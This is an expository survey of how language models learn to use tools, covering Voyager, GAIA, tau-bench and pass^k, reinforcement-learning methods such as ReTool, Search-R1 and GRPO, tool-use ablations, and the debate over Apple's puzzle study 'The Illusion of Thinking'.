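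Gorilla and ToolLLaMA called tools that people had made. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote its own tools while playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced equipment. GPT-4 controlled the character by writing JavaScript programs and did not have to interpret the game's graphics.

GPT-4 proposed a task suited to Voyager's current situation, wrote a program for it, and received feedback from the game and any error messages. In one case it tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and the error led it to rewrite the program to make a wooden axe. A second instance of GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.

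The software saved each successful program in a skill library under a name such as `craftStoneShovel`. For a new task, it compared descriptions to find the five most relevant programs and put them in the prompt, so GPT-4 could call them from new code. The model's weights never changed, so everything it kept from earlier tasks was in text and code outside the network.

The researchers ran Voyager with and without the library to measure what it added. The library made little difference early in the game. Voyager needed an average of 6 rounds of prompting to make wooden tools with the library and 7 without it. Stone tools took 11 rounds with the library and 9 without, and iron tools took 21 with it and 29 without. Only one run in three reached diamond tools with the library, and none did without it.

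The benefit was clearer when the researchers put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it tasks it had not attempted. The table shows the average number of rounds needed, with successful runs in brackets.

| Task | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
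| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

The library also helped AutoGPT, another program that used GPT-4 to split a goal into smaller ones and work through them in a loop like ReAct's. AutoGPT succeeded in 4 of 12 runs on these tasks with Voyager's library and in none without it.

With three runs per condition, the single diamond-tool success could easily be luck, but the library reduced the number of rounds on all four new tasks. Still, most of Voyager's lead over AutoGPT must have come from other parts of the system, because AutoGPT needed 92 rounds on average to make wooden tools, compared with 7 for Voyager without its library.

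### Simple questions that needed several tools

GPT-4 with plugins could look up facts, read files and run code, but it was still poor at combining these abilities. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are easy for people to understand but tedious to answer. One of the simplest is how many people had enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. A harder one starts with a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The reader has to identify the astronaut who appears smaller, find the members of that astronaut's group, and work out which one spent the least time in space.

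Each question has one short answer that software can check. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and five steps, Level 2 questions need several tools and about five to ten steps, and Level 3 has no limit on either. These were the scores in per cent:

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| AutoGPT, using GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
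| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| First page of web search results | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |

Across all levels, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The 15% overstates GPT-4's ability to use tools on its own, because the researchers selected the plugins for each question by hand. AutoGPT chose its own tools, and on Level 2 it scored lower than GPT-4 without tools. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's settings were partly responsible, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tool choice.

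Tools could not fix errors in reasoning either. Some Level 1 questions are puzzles that include all the information needed to solve them. One asks which piece of a dismantled Rubik's cube is missing, and GPT-4 got it wrong.

The human score is also slightly inflated, though not by enough to account for a gap of 77 points. It comes from the annotators who checked the questions and includes only questions that passed the check. Mialon and colleagues corrected or removed questions when annotators disagreed for reasons other than a simple mistake.

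GAIA's original scores are now a historical baseline. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4 at 64.8% on the 165 public questions. Researchers still run newer models on the benchmark. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), for example, uses some GAIA Level 1 questions to study how much a small OpenAI model from March 2026 varies between runs.

### Serving the same customer eight times

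Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* around customer service because, unlike GAIA questions, customer requests can arrive incomplete and mistakes in handling them can affect the outside world. The name, pronounced "tau-bench", stands for tool, agent and user. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal by making a series of tool calls.

The benchmark has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent receives a policy document and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following hidden instructions. In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one of these is possible, she will take whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to get this information through conversation, check the policy and make the right change.

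Software scores the result. The final database must exactly match the expected one, and the agent's messages must contain any information the customer needed. In the example, the only change to the database should be the return of the water bottle, and the messages must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. This check can miss some policy violations, such as processing the return without first getting the customer's confirmation.

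OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, completing 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 44.2% and 34.7%. With the strongest models, built-in function calling consistently beat prompts that asked for a ReAct-style format in plain text, which suggests that training on tool calls had helped.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure whether an agent succeeds every time. They run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and calculate

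$$\text{pass\^{}}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ means the average over tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five runs of a task. The five runs form ten possible pairs, and both runs succeeded in three of those pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 30%.

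If an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task (pass^8) is $0.6^8$, or about 1.7%. A shop that gave it 1,000 requests a day would have about 400 mistakes to correct and might not know which requests had gone wrong.

GPT-4o's measured pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%, well above 1.7%, because the tasks varied in difficulty. If an agent had a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, its average would still be 60%. Its pass^8 would be

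$$\frac{0.9^8+0.3^8}{2}\approx 0.22$$

with almost all of that coming from the easier half. GPT-4o was therefore fairly dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others. The researchers had set the agent's own sampling randomness to zero, so much of the variation between runs probably came from how the simulated customer worded the same request.

The τ-bench paper also examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In just over half, GPT-4o gave the customer wrong or incomplete information, or called a suitable tool with the wrong arguments. One customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter, and GPT-4o failed to find the one lamp in stock that fitted. In a quarter of the failures, it made the wrong decision, often because it had overlooked a rule. For instance, the policy allowed only one exchange per order, but GPT-4o exchanged the first of two items separately and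 then could not exchange the second. In the remaining cases, it did only part of what the customer had asked for.

In another experiment, removing the policy document lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.4 percentage points in the shop and 22.4 at the airline. The model could often guess the shop's rules, which are close to common sense, but the airline's are more arbitrary. For example, baggage allowances depend on both membership level and cabin class.

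Newer models have long since replaced those scored in 2024, but researchers still use the benchmark in 2026. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes it partly because its long conversations make it possible to measure consistency and the build-up of errors. τ²-bench, an extension described in *MUA-RL* (2025), adds 114 telecom support tasks in which the customer can also call tools, for example to change a setting on their own phone when a technician asks. *CAST* (2026) reports pass^k on both the original benchmark and τ-trait, a version that gives the simulated customers different personalities and adds telecom and telehealth tasks.

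## 2025 and 2026: models learn when to use tools by trial and reward

Gorilla and ToolLLaMA learned to call tools by copying finished examples, which show what a good call looks like but give little information about which calls were worth making. Hu and colleagues trace a move since 2024 towards letting models make their own attempts and training them with feedback on the results. TALM did a simple version of this in 2022 by retraining on its own successful attempts, while the newer methods also learn from failed ones.

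### o3 calls tools while it reasons

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, which both write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI (2025) reports that it used reinforcement learning to teach them when to use tools as well as how, and OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* describes the calls as part of the chain of thought. If a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, o3 can search for utility data, write Python code for a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result. It can also crop, rotate or enlarge an image the user uploaded.

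With Python, o3 averaged 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and o4-mini averaged 99.5%. OpenAI warned against comparing these scores with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam much easier. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a short program can answer some questions by checking every case.

OpenAI's announcement does not describe the training algorithm. Several other groups published theirs in the same year.

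### Running real code during training

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, the model learned by imitation. An automatic procedure replaced the manual calculations in written solutions to maths problems with code and its output, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten solutions that still reached the right answer.

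Reinforcement learning came next. The model attempted problems with access to a Python sandbox, which returned results and error messages. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. It received no reward for using Python or for writing code that ran.

They also trained versions with one of the ingredients missing. The table gives average scores in per cent over 32 runs of each exam.

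| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | not reported |
| Imitation only, with Python | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, without Python | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, with Python | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The version without Python trained for 1,080 steps and the full version for only 400, so extra training does not explain the full version's higher scores. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Python added 27 points on one exam and about 13 on the other, and each exam has only 30 questions.

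By the end of reinforcement learning, about 98% of the model's responses contained code, and the average program was nearly five times as long as at the start. The model also wrote its first program earlier in the response. Responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, probably because code had replaced long written calculations.

The model also began to repair its own programs. One problem asks how often a rule for making change, always taking the largest coin that fits, uses the fewest possible coins. With coins of 1, 10 and 25 cents, the rule uses nine coins to make 42 cents, although four tens and two ones would do. The model's first program crashed because it called a function it had not defined. The model read the error message, wrote "Oops", and produced a complete version that ran. Feng and colleagues call this ability emergent because their examples did not explicitly teach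 it. But the original model had presumably read plenty of debugging before this training, so reinforcement learning may have brought out an existing habit rather than created a new one.

### Learning to search without demonstrations

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) skipped the imitation stage in *Search-R1*. Their prompt instructs the model to reason first, explains the search format, and allows any number of searches. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence telling it to rethink. The model receives a reward only when its final answer exactly matches the expected one.

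On seven question-answering datasets, including HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the method beat retrieval-augmented generation and similar baselines by an average of 41% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% with a 3-billion-parameter one. These are relative gains, so a rise from 30% to 42% would count as 40%. *ReSearch* (2025) describes another system that used reinforcement learning to learn when to search, without examples of reasoning to imitate.

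Some developers still start with imitation because reinforcement learning has little to reinforce when a model rarely makes a valid call. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes this approach for a system that carries out long web research. Imitation establishes reliable basic behaviour, reinforcement learning improves on it, and the trained model can then generate examples for the next round.

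Researchers disagree about how much models can learn from a single reward at the end. Jin and colleagues found it sufficient for search. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) consider it too coarse for tasks that involve several tools with different arguments, because a wrong final answer does not show which call caused it, so they also reward the details of tool use. The disagreement may come partly from the tasks. A search takes one short query, but booking a flight might take a dozen arguments, which must all be correct.

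### One training step

ReTool used PPO, an algorithm in which a second network estimates how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Search-R1 also supports, replaces that estimate with the average reward from several attempts at the same problem.

A GRPO step on the multiplication 48,271,936 × 73,915,482 could go as follows. The model makes four attempts, with its usual random choice of tokens, and the software really runs any Python code it writes. A checker then gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The advantage of attempt $k$ measures how its reward $r_k$ compares with the rest of the group:

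$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation. In practice, a small constant is added to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

| Attempt | What the model does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the product directly and gets several digits wrong | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Calls Python and copies the result | 1 | +1.73 |
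| 3 | Calls Python and miscopies one digit | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Does long multiplication in text and misses a carry | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the second attempt's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73. Training makes the tokens in that attempt more likely and the tokens in the other three less likely.

All the tokens the model wrote in an attempt share the same advantage, so the correct Python call in attempt 3 becomes slightly less likely because the model later miscopied a digit. Over thousands of problems, such errors tend to average out, since attempts with a sensible call succeed more often than attempts without one. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

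The update has to leave out the text that came from tools. Leaving aside a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the quantity that Jin and colleagues maximise for each attempt is

$$J_k=\frac{1}{\sum_t I_{k,t}}\sum_t I_{k,t}\,\min\big(\rho_{k,t}A_k,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{k,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\big)$$

The mask $I_{k,t}$ is 1 if the model wrote token $t$ and 0 if a tool returned it. The ratio $\rho_{k,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt. The clip function limits the size of each change. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, for example, raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt by more than 20% does not increase the objective further.

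In attempt 2, the mask is 1 for the Python call, 0 for the sixteen digits Python returned, and 1 again where the model copies those digits into its answer. Jin and colleagues report that the mask makes training more stable.

### Where the practice tasks come from

This kind of training needs many tasks with checkable results. Maths competitions provide some, but real customer databases and live services are hard to use in training. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports that the developers of several models relied mainly on synthetic data for this stage. Its examples include Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. According to the paper, these developers have not released the data or explained in detail how they made it.

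Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe in *ToolOrchestra* how they create tasks with a language model. The model generates a database for a subject and a set of tools for reading and changing it. It then writes user requests, the correct sequence of calls for each, and any information the user needs to receive. The researchers discard a task if the correct calls produce an error, if models fail it in all eight attempts, or if a model can complete it without doing anything. They score attempts much as τ-bench does.

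Su and colleagues used these tasks to train Orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter model whose tools include larger language models such as GPT-5. Calling GPT-5 for everything would be expensive, so the reward also depends on cost, waiting time and the user's preferences among tools. A failed attempt gets no reward, however cheap it was. On τ²-bench, Orchestrator called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps and still scored higher than a system that used GPT-5 for every step. Models without this training chose poorly among the available tools. GPT-5 mostly delegated to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 relied heavily on GPT-5.

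### A reward for early code that backfired

Models rewarded only for correct final answers often do most of their reasoning in text, then run Python to finish or check the calculation. Lin and Xu (2025) tried to make Qwen3-8B use Python earlier because they suspected that a model would reason more flexibly if it could experiment with code from the start. Their paper, *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, also offers proofs that tools enlarge what a model can do.

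Their first method added a bonus to the reward for each correct attempt that contained code:

$$R_i=1+\delta\cdot\text{clip}\left(\frac{p_i-\text{mean}(p)}{\text{std}(p)},-c,c\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of the first code call in attempt $i$, and $c$ limits the size of the bonus. The coefficient $\delta$ is negative, so earlier calls earn more. Training soon became unstable and the reward collapsed, although the bonus looks harmless if $\delta$ is small.

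The cause was the way GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are correct, with their first code calls at tokens 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000. With $\delta=-0.1$ and no value large enough to reach the limit $c$, the numbers are:

| First code call | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.107 | +1.07 |
| 2,000 | 1.053 | +0.53 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0 |
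| 6,000 | 0.840 | −1.60 |

Subtracting the mean removes the 1 that every attempt earned for being correct. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the small differences in timing that remain. The last attempt is correct, but training pushes the model away from it almost three times as strongly as from the wrong answers in the multiplication example. A smaller bonus would not help, because with $\delta=-0.001$ the differences in reward and the standard deviation both shrink by a factor of 100, so the advantages stay the same.

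Lin and Xu's second method leaves the reward alone and adjusts the advantage afterwards:

$$s_i=\frac{\delta\,(p_i-\bar p)}{\bar L},\qquad A_i=a_i+\text{clip}(s_i,\,-k a_i,\,k a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the ordinary advantage for correctness, and $s_i$ is the adjustment before clipping. The averages $\bar p$ and $\bar L$ are the position of the first call and the length, taken over the correct responses that used code. The clipped adjustment is at most a fraction $k$ of $a_i$, and $k$ is below 1, so the adjustment can't turn credit for a correct answer into a penalty.

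Suppose the attempt with its first call at token 3,000 had been wrong. The other three would each have an ordinary advantage of 0.58. If the attempts average 8,000 tokens, one of the paper's settings, $\delta=-2$ and $k=0.7$, changes those advantages to 0.98, 0.83 and 0.17. Correct attempts with earlier first calls get larger advantages, but the advantage of every correct attempt stays positive. When all four attempts are correct, the ordinary advantages and the adjustment are both zero.

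This version trained stably and led the model to call code earlier and more often. On AIME 2025, the average position of the first code call moved from about token 4,000 to token 1,000, and the number of code rounds per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. The change was even larger on one hard problem. After the original training, the model wrote no code in 4 of 16 responses and made a median of two calls. With the new version, it called Python in all 16, with a median of 13 calls.

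Accuracy on this exam did not clearly change. Lin and Xu inspected many responses and found no pointless code inserted just to collect the bonus, so the extra programs seem to have been real attempts to solve the problems. This result counts against the idea that earlier experimentation would improve the model's reasoning, at least for an 8-billion-parameter model on problems of this kind. It also makes the number of tool calls a poor measure of how well a model uses tools.

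### Adding tools to a model that already reasons well

Giving a strong reasoning model access to Python can lower its accuracy. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offered Python to two Qwen3 models already trained to write long chains of thought. The 30-billion-parameter model almost never used it, yet its accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, fell from 66.0% to 58.0%. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.3%.

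Even when the larger model called Python, the call could come too late to help. In one problem, it had to count arrangements, treating rotations and reflections of the same arrangement as one. The correct answer was 88, but the model's written reasoning led to 75.625, which cannot be a count. It then wrote a program based on the same mistaken assumptions, and the program rounded the result down to 75.

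Cheng and colleagues developed a full training procedure to fix this, again using imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Most of their findings are about which examples the model should imitate.

The researchers compared two teacher models with almost identical accuracy. One, gpt-oss-120b, wrote many short pieces of code that built on earlier results. The other, MiniMax-M2.7, wrote longer programs and used Python less. gpt-oss-120b was the better teacher, probably because the small model could write short programs more reliably. The researchers also looked for problems that the teacher solved much more often with Python than without it. After training on these, the small model scored 75.0% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, compared with 69.6% after training on randomly chosen problems.

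Learning to imitate tool use made the small model much worse at reasoning without tools. After it was trained only on examples with Python, its BeyondAIME score without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It kept writing programs even though nothing could run them, made up their output, and reasoned from that. It hit the length limit in 44% of cases. Adding examples of ordinary written reasoning to the training data raised the score to 49.0%, still below where it started.

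The amount of imitation also affected whether reinforcement learning worked. Early in imitation, the 30-billion-parameter model called tools often but with little benefit. Its calls later became useful, and then it began to copy the teacher's quirks. Cheng and colleagues started reinforcement learning from versions saved after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the examples. Only the 8-pass version trained successfully, although the 16-pass version started with a higher score.

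For reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded only correct answers and chose problems hard enough that Python would often be worth using. They also generated fresh attempts for every update, because training collapsed when they reused one batch for four updates.

When tested without tools, the finished models, TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B, mostly reasoned better than the models they started from. On BeyondAIME without Python, TRICE-4B rose from 54.3% to 58.5% and TRICE-30B from 65.9% to 71.0%. However, TRICE-4B's score without tools on AIME 2025 fell from 82.5% to 79.2%, or about one question in 30. In most cases, reinforcement learning on hard problems seems to have more than reversed the losses from imitation.

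### Answers that a tool rescues and answers that it spoils

A model that scores higher after training with a tool may have become better at using the tool or better at the task itself. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects for crop-and-zoom, a tool that enlarges part of an image.

They trained two models that read images and text. Qwen3-VL had learned crop-and-zoom before its release, and Qwen2.5-VL had not. At 21 points during training, the researchers tested the same weights with the tool and without it on six benchmarks. They call accuracy without the tool the model's intrinsic capability. The difference between the two accuracies is

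$$\text{Acc}_{\text{tool}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{no tool}}=\text{rescued}-\text{spoiled}$$

A question counts as rescued if the model gets it wrong without the tool and right when the tool is available, and as spoiled if the reverse happens. Ma and colleagues also recorded whether the model called the tool each time, because describing a tool in the prompt can change an answer even if the model never calls it.

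Here is how a score could rise without any growth in the tool's contribution, using invented results for 100 questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 60 | 70 |
| Rescued by access to the tool | 12 | 8 |
| Spoiled by access to the tool | 6 | 2 |
| Right with the tool | 66 | 76 |

The score with the tool rises by 10 points, but so does the score without it. The tool adds six points both times.

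The real results followed a similar pattern. The number of spoiled answers fell steadily in both models. The number of answers rescued by tool calls rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, but declined in Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues added up the size of the changes from each source over all of training. The tool's share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, and intrinsic improvement made up the rest.

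These shares measure the size of each change but not its direction. Qwen3-VL's tool-related change was negative because the model improved faster without crop-and-zoom than with it, which shrank the tool's advantage. Its share of 0.22 therefore does not mean that the tool produced 22% of the model's improvement.

A control experiment supports the main finding. The researchers repeated the training without any tool and tested the resulting models without tools. Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4%, compared with 63.6% after training with the tool, and Qwen3-VL reached 67.8%, compared with 68.1%. Practice on the questions improved the models by about the same amount either way.

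The models had also not fully learned when to call the tool. Ma and colleagues collected 370 questions from three of the benchmarks that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after training, with or without the tool. The model had not called the tool on 271 of them. They read a random 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. On the other 99 questions, the model did call the tool. It cropped the wrong area in 52 and misread a suitable crop in 37. In the remaining 10, the crop was still hard to make out after enlargement.

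ReTool's version without Python is a similar control for mathematics, where the tool made a much bigger difference. Python can help more because it can do calculations that the model can't reliably do in text, while crop-and-zoom only enlarges details in an image the model already has.

### The same model with tools on and off

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, has become a common test for systems with tools. Some of the questions and their answers are online, so models with search may find the answers there. When OpenAI tested o3 with browsing, it blocked websites where models had found answers before. It also had another model read every attempt, and marked wrong any that had used a page whose main purpose was to give the answer. Other developers may use different safeguards, so scores with browsing are hard to compare across companies.

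Comparisons between different systems don't isolate the effect of tools either. Su and colleagues report 37.1% for Orchestrator on this exam and 35.1% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 is one of the tools Orchestrator can call. The result shows that a small model can manage a larger one well, but the two-point difference doesn't measure how much tools add.

The clearest way to measure what tools add is to keep a model's weights the same and change only its access to tools. The table compares scores, in per cent, with and without Python for Cheng and colleagues' models, and with and without crop-and-zoom for Ma and colleagues' models.

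| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | BeyondAIME | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| TRICE-4B | BeyondAIME | 58.5 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | BeyondAIME | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| TRICE-30B | BeyondAIME | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| TRICE-4B | AIME 2025 | 79.2 | 96.7 |
| TRICE-30B | AIME 2025 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| TRICE-4B | HMMT 2025 | 71.3 | 86.7 |
| TRICE-30B | HMMT 2025 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
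| TRICE-4B | APEX 2025 | 5.6 | 13.9 |
| TRICE-30B | APEX 2025 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Six image tests | 48.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | Six image tests | 53.0 | 61.2 |

APEX 2025 is a set of olympiad problems on which most open models score close to zero. The image scores are far below what the two models reached after training, so they evidently come from before that training.

The settings differ between rows. The TRICE models' scores with Python reflect a generous allowance of up to 80,000 tokens and 128 calls per problem. The scores for the two Qwen3-Thinking models come from a separate, preliminary test, which is why the 30-billion-parameter model has 66.0% here and 65.9% in the main evaluation.

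Qwen2.5-VL, which had not trained with the crop-and-zoom tool, lost accuracy when given it, while Qwen3-VL gained accuracy. The tool's description alone can cause part of the loss. When Ma and colleagues described the tool in the prompt but prevented it from running, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points for Qwen3-VL. A similar effect might explain why the larger Qwen3-Thinking model did worse with Python available, even though the model hardly ever used it.

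Ma and colleagues' subtraction gives a very different result for Python. Over Cheng and colleagues' full training, the 30-billion-parameter model gained 24.5 points on BeyondAIME with tools (from 58.0% to 82.5%) but only about 5 without them, so roughly four-fifths of the improvement depended on having Python. The proportion is about the same for the 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model had started out scoring 8 points lower with Python than without it, so some of its improvement only made up that difference.

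## From June 2025: do models fail at long puzzles because they cannot reason or because they cannot run code?

Cheng and colleagues' models improved mostly when they had Python, which raises the question of what they lacked without it. Researchers had been arguing over a similar question since June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles but no tools, and reported that every model's accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. They took this as a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning. Critics replied that the failures had other causes, such as limits on how long an answer a model can write or the lack of a code interpreter.

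### Four puzzles of adjustable size

A model may have seen the questions in a maths benchmark during training, and researchers can't easily make those questions harder by a controlled amount. Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles instead, because a single number, $N$, sets the size of each one and a simulator can check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $N$ disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^N-1$ |
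| Checker Jumping | Swap $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | $(N+1)^2-1$ |
| River Crossing | Take $N$ actors and their $N$ agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to $N$ |
| Blocks World | Rearrange $N$ blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of any stack | Roughly proportional to $N$ |

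The formula for the Tower of Hanoi follows from what has to happen to the largest disk. It can't move until the other $N-1$ disks are all on the spare peg, and getting them there is a smaller Tower of Hanoi. The largest disk then moves once, and the smaller disks have to move again to end up on top of it. If $T(N)$ is the minimum number of moves, then

$$T(N)=2\,T(N-1)+1,\qquad T(1)=1$$

This gives 1, 3, 7 and 15 moves for one to four disks, and $2^N-1$ moves for $N$ disks. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves but requires no new idea.

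The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, a similar pair of DeepSeek models (R1 and V3), and OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The answer had to list every move, and an attempt failed if it contained one illegal move.

On small puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Close to that point, they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had tokens left.

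The number of moves did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, making its first mistake as early as move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing examples are rare on the web, so few appeared in the models' training data.

In another experiment, the researchers put a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. The same happened with Checker Jumping, which the researchers added because models were less likely to know its solution already. The Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret because the procedure in that prompt is a trial-and-error search that backs up whenever it gets stuck. Following it by hand could take far more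 work than writing down the solution.

### Answers that were too long and puzzles with no solution

Lawsen (2025) objected that long solutions don't fit within the 64,000-token limit. He made the argument in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks, 82,000 for 13 and 328,000 for 15. Failures at 13 or more disks are therefore not evidence about a model's reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those sizes.

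The output limit doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. In his first version, Lawsen assumed that models had to repeat the whole list at every step, and he miscounted the tokens per move. In the revised version, he corrects both errors, accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. As evidence, he cites another user's replication, in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

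Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves near the beginning of the list, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Some models may well have given up on long lists, but that can't account for these mistakes, because a model that stops early leaves out the end.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the effect of answer length by asking for the Tower of Hanoi solution in stages. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the disks and asked for the next few moves, then started a new request from the resulting position. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching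 the goal.

The Tower of Hanoi failure therefore persisted even when output length was not the obstacle, at least for one model with ten trials per setting. But solving in stages adds its own difficulty, because each new request gives the positions of the disks but not the model's place in its plan, which the model has to work out again each time.

The River Crossing results were less reliable. The puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people. Lawsen pointed out that the original test included larger groups and marked the models wrong for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and replied that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs. To avoid such problems, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size.

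When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, the kind used in the 11-move puzzle that Apple's models had failed. It also got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. This is easier than it sounds because, with four seats, the pairs never have to split up. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences work and there is no such shortcut. The failure on very short River Crossing puzzles therefore seems to have been partly a weakness of the particular models Apple tested.

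Another objection was that choosing tokens at random could introduce errors into a long list of moves. Small error rates compound, as in long multiplication. A model that got 99.9% of its moves right would complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks without error only about 36% of the time, since $0.999^{1023}\approx 0.36$. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which always selects the most probable token. R1 collapsed at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with random sampling, so randomness had, if anything, helped.

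They also pointed out that models failed at River Crossing with 11 moves and Checker Jumping with 24, which are short enough that small errors have little chance to build up. A model that got 95% of its moves right would still complete an 11-move puzzle 57% of the time.

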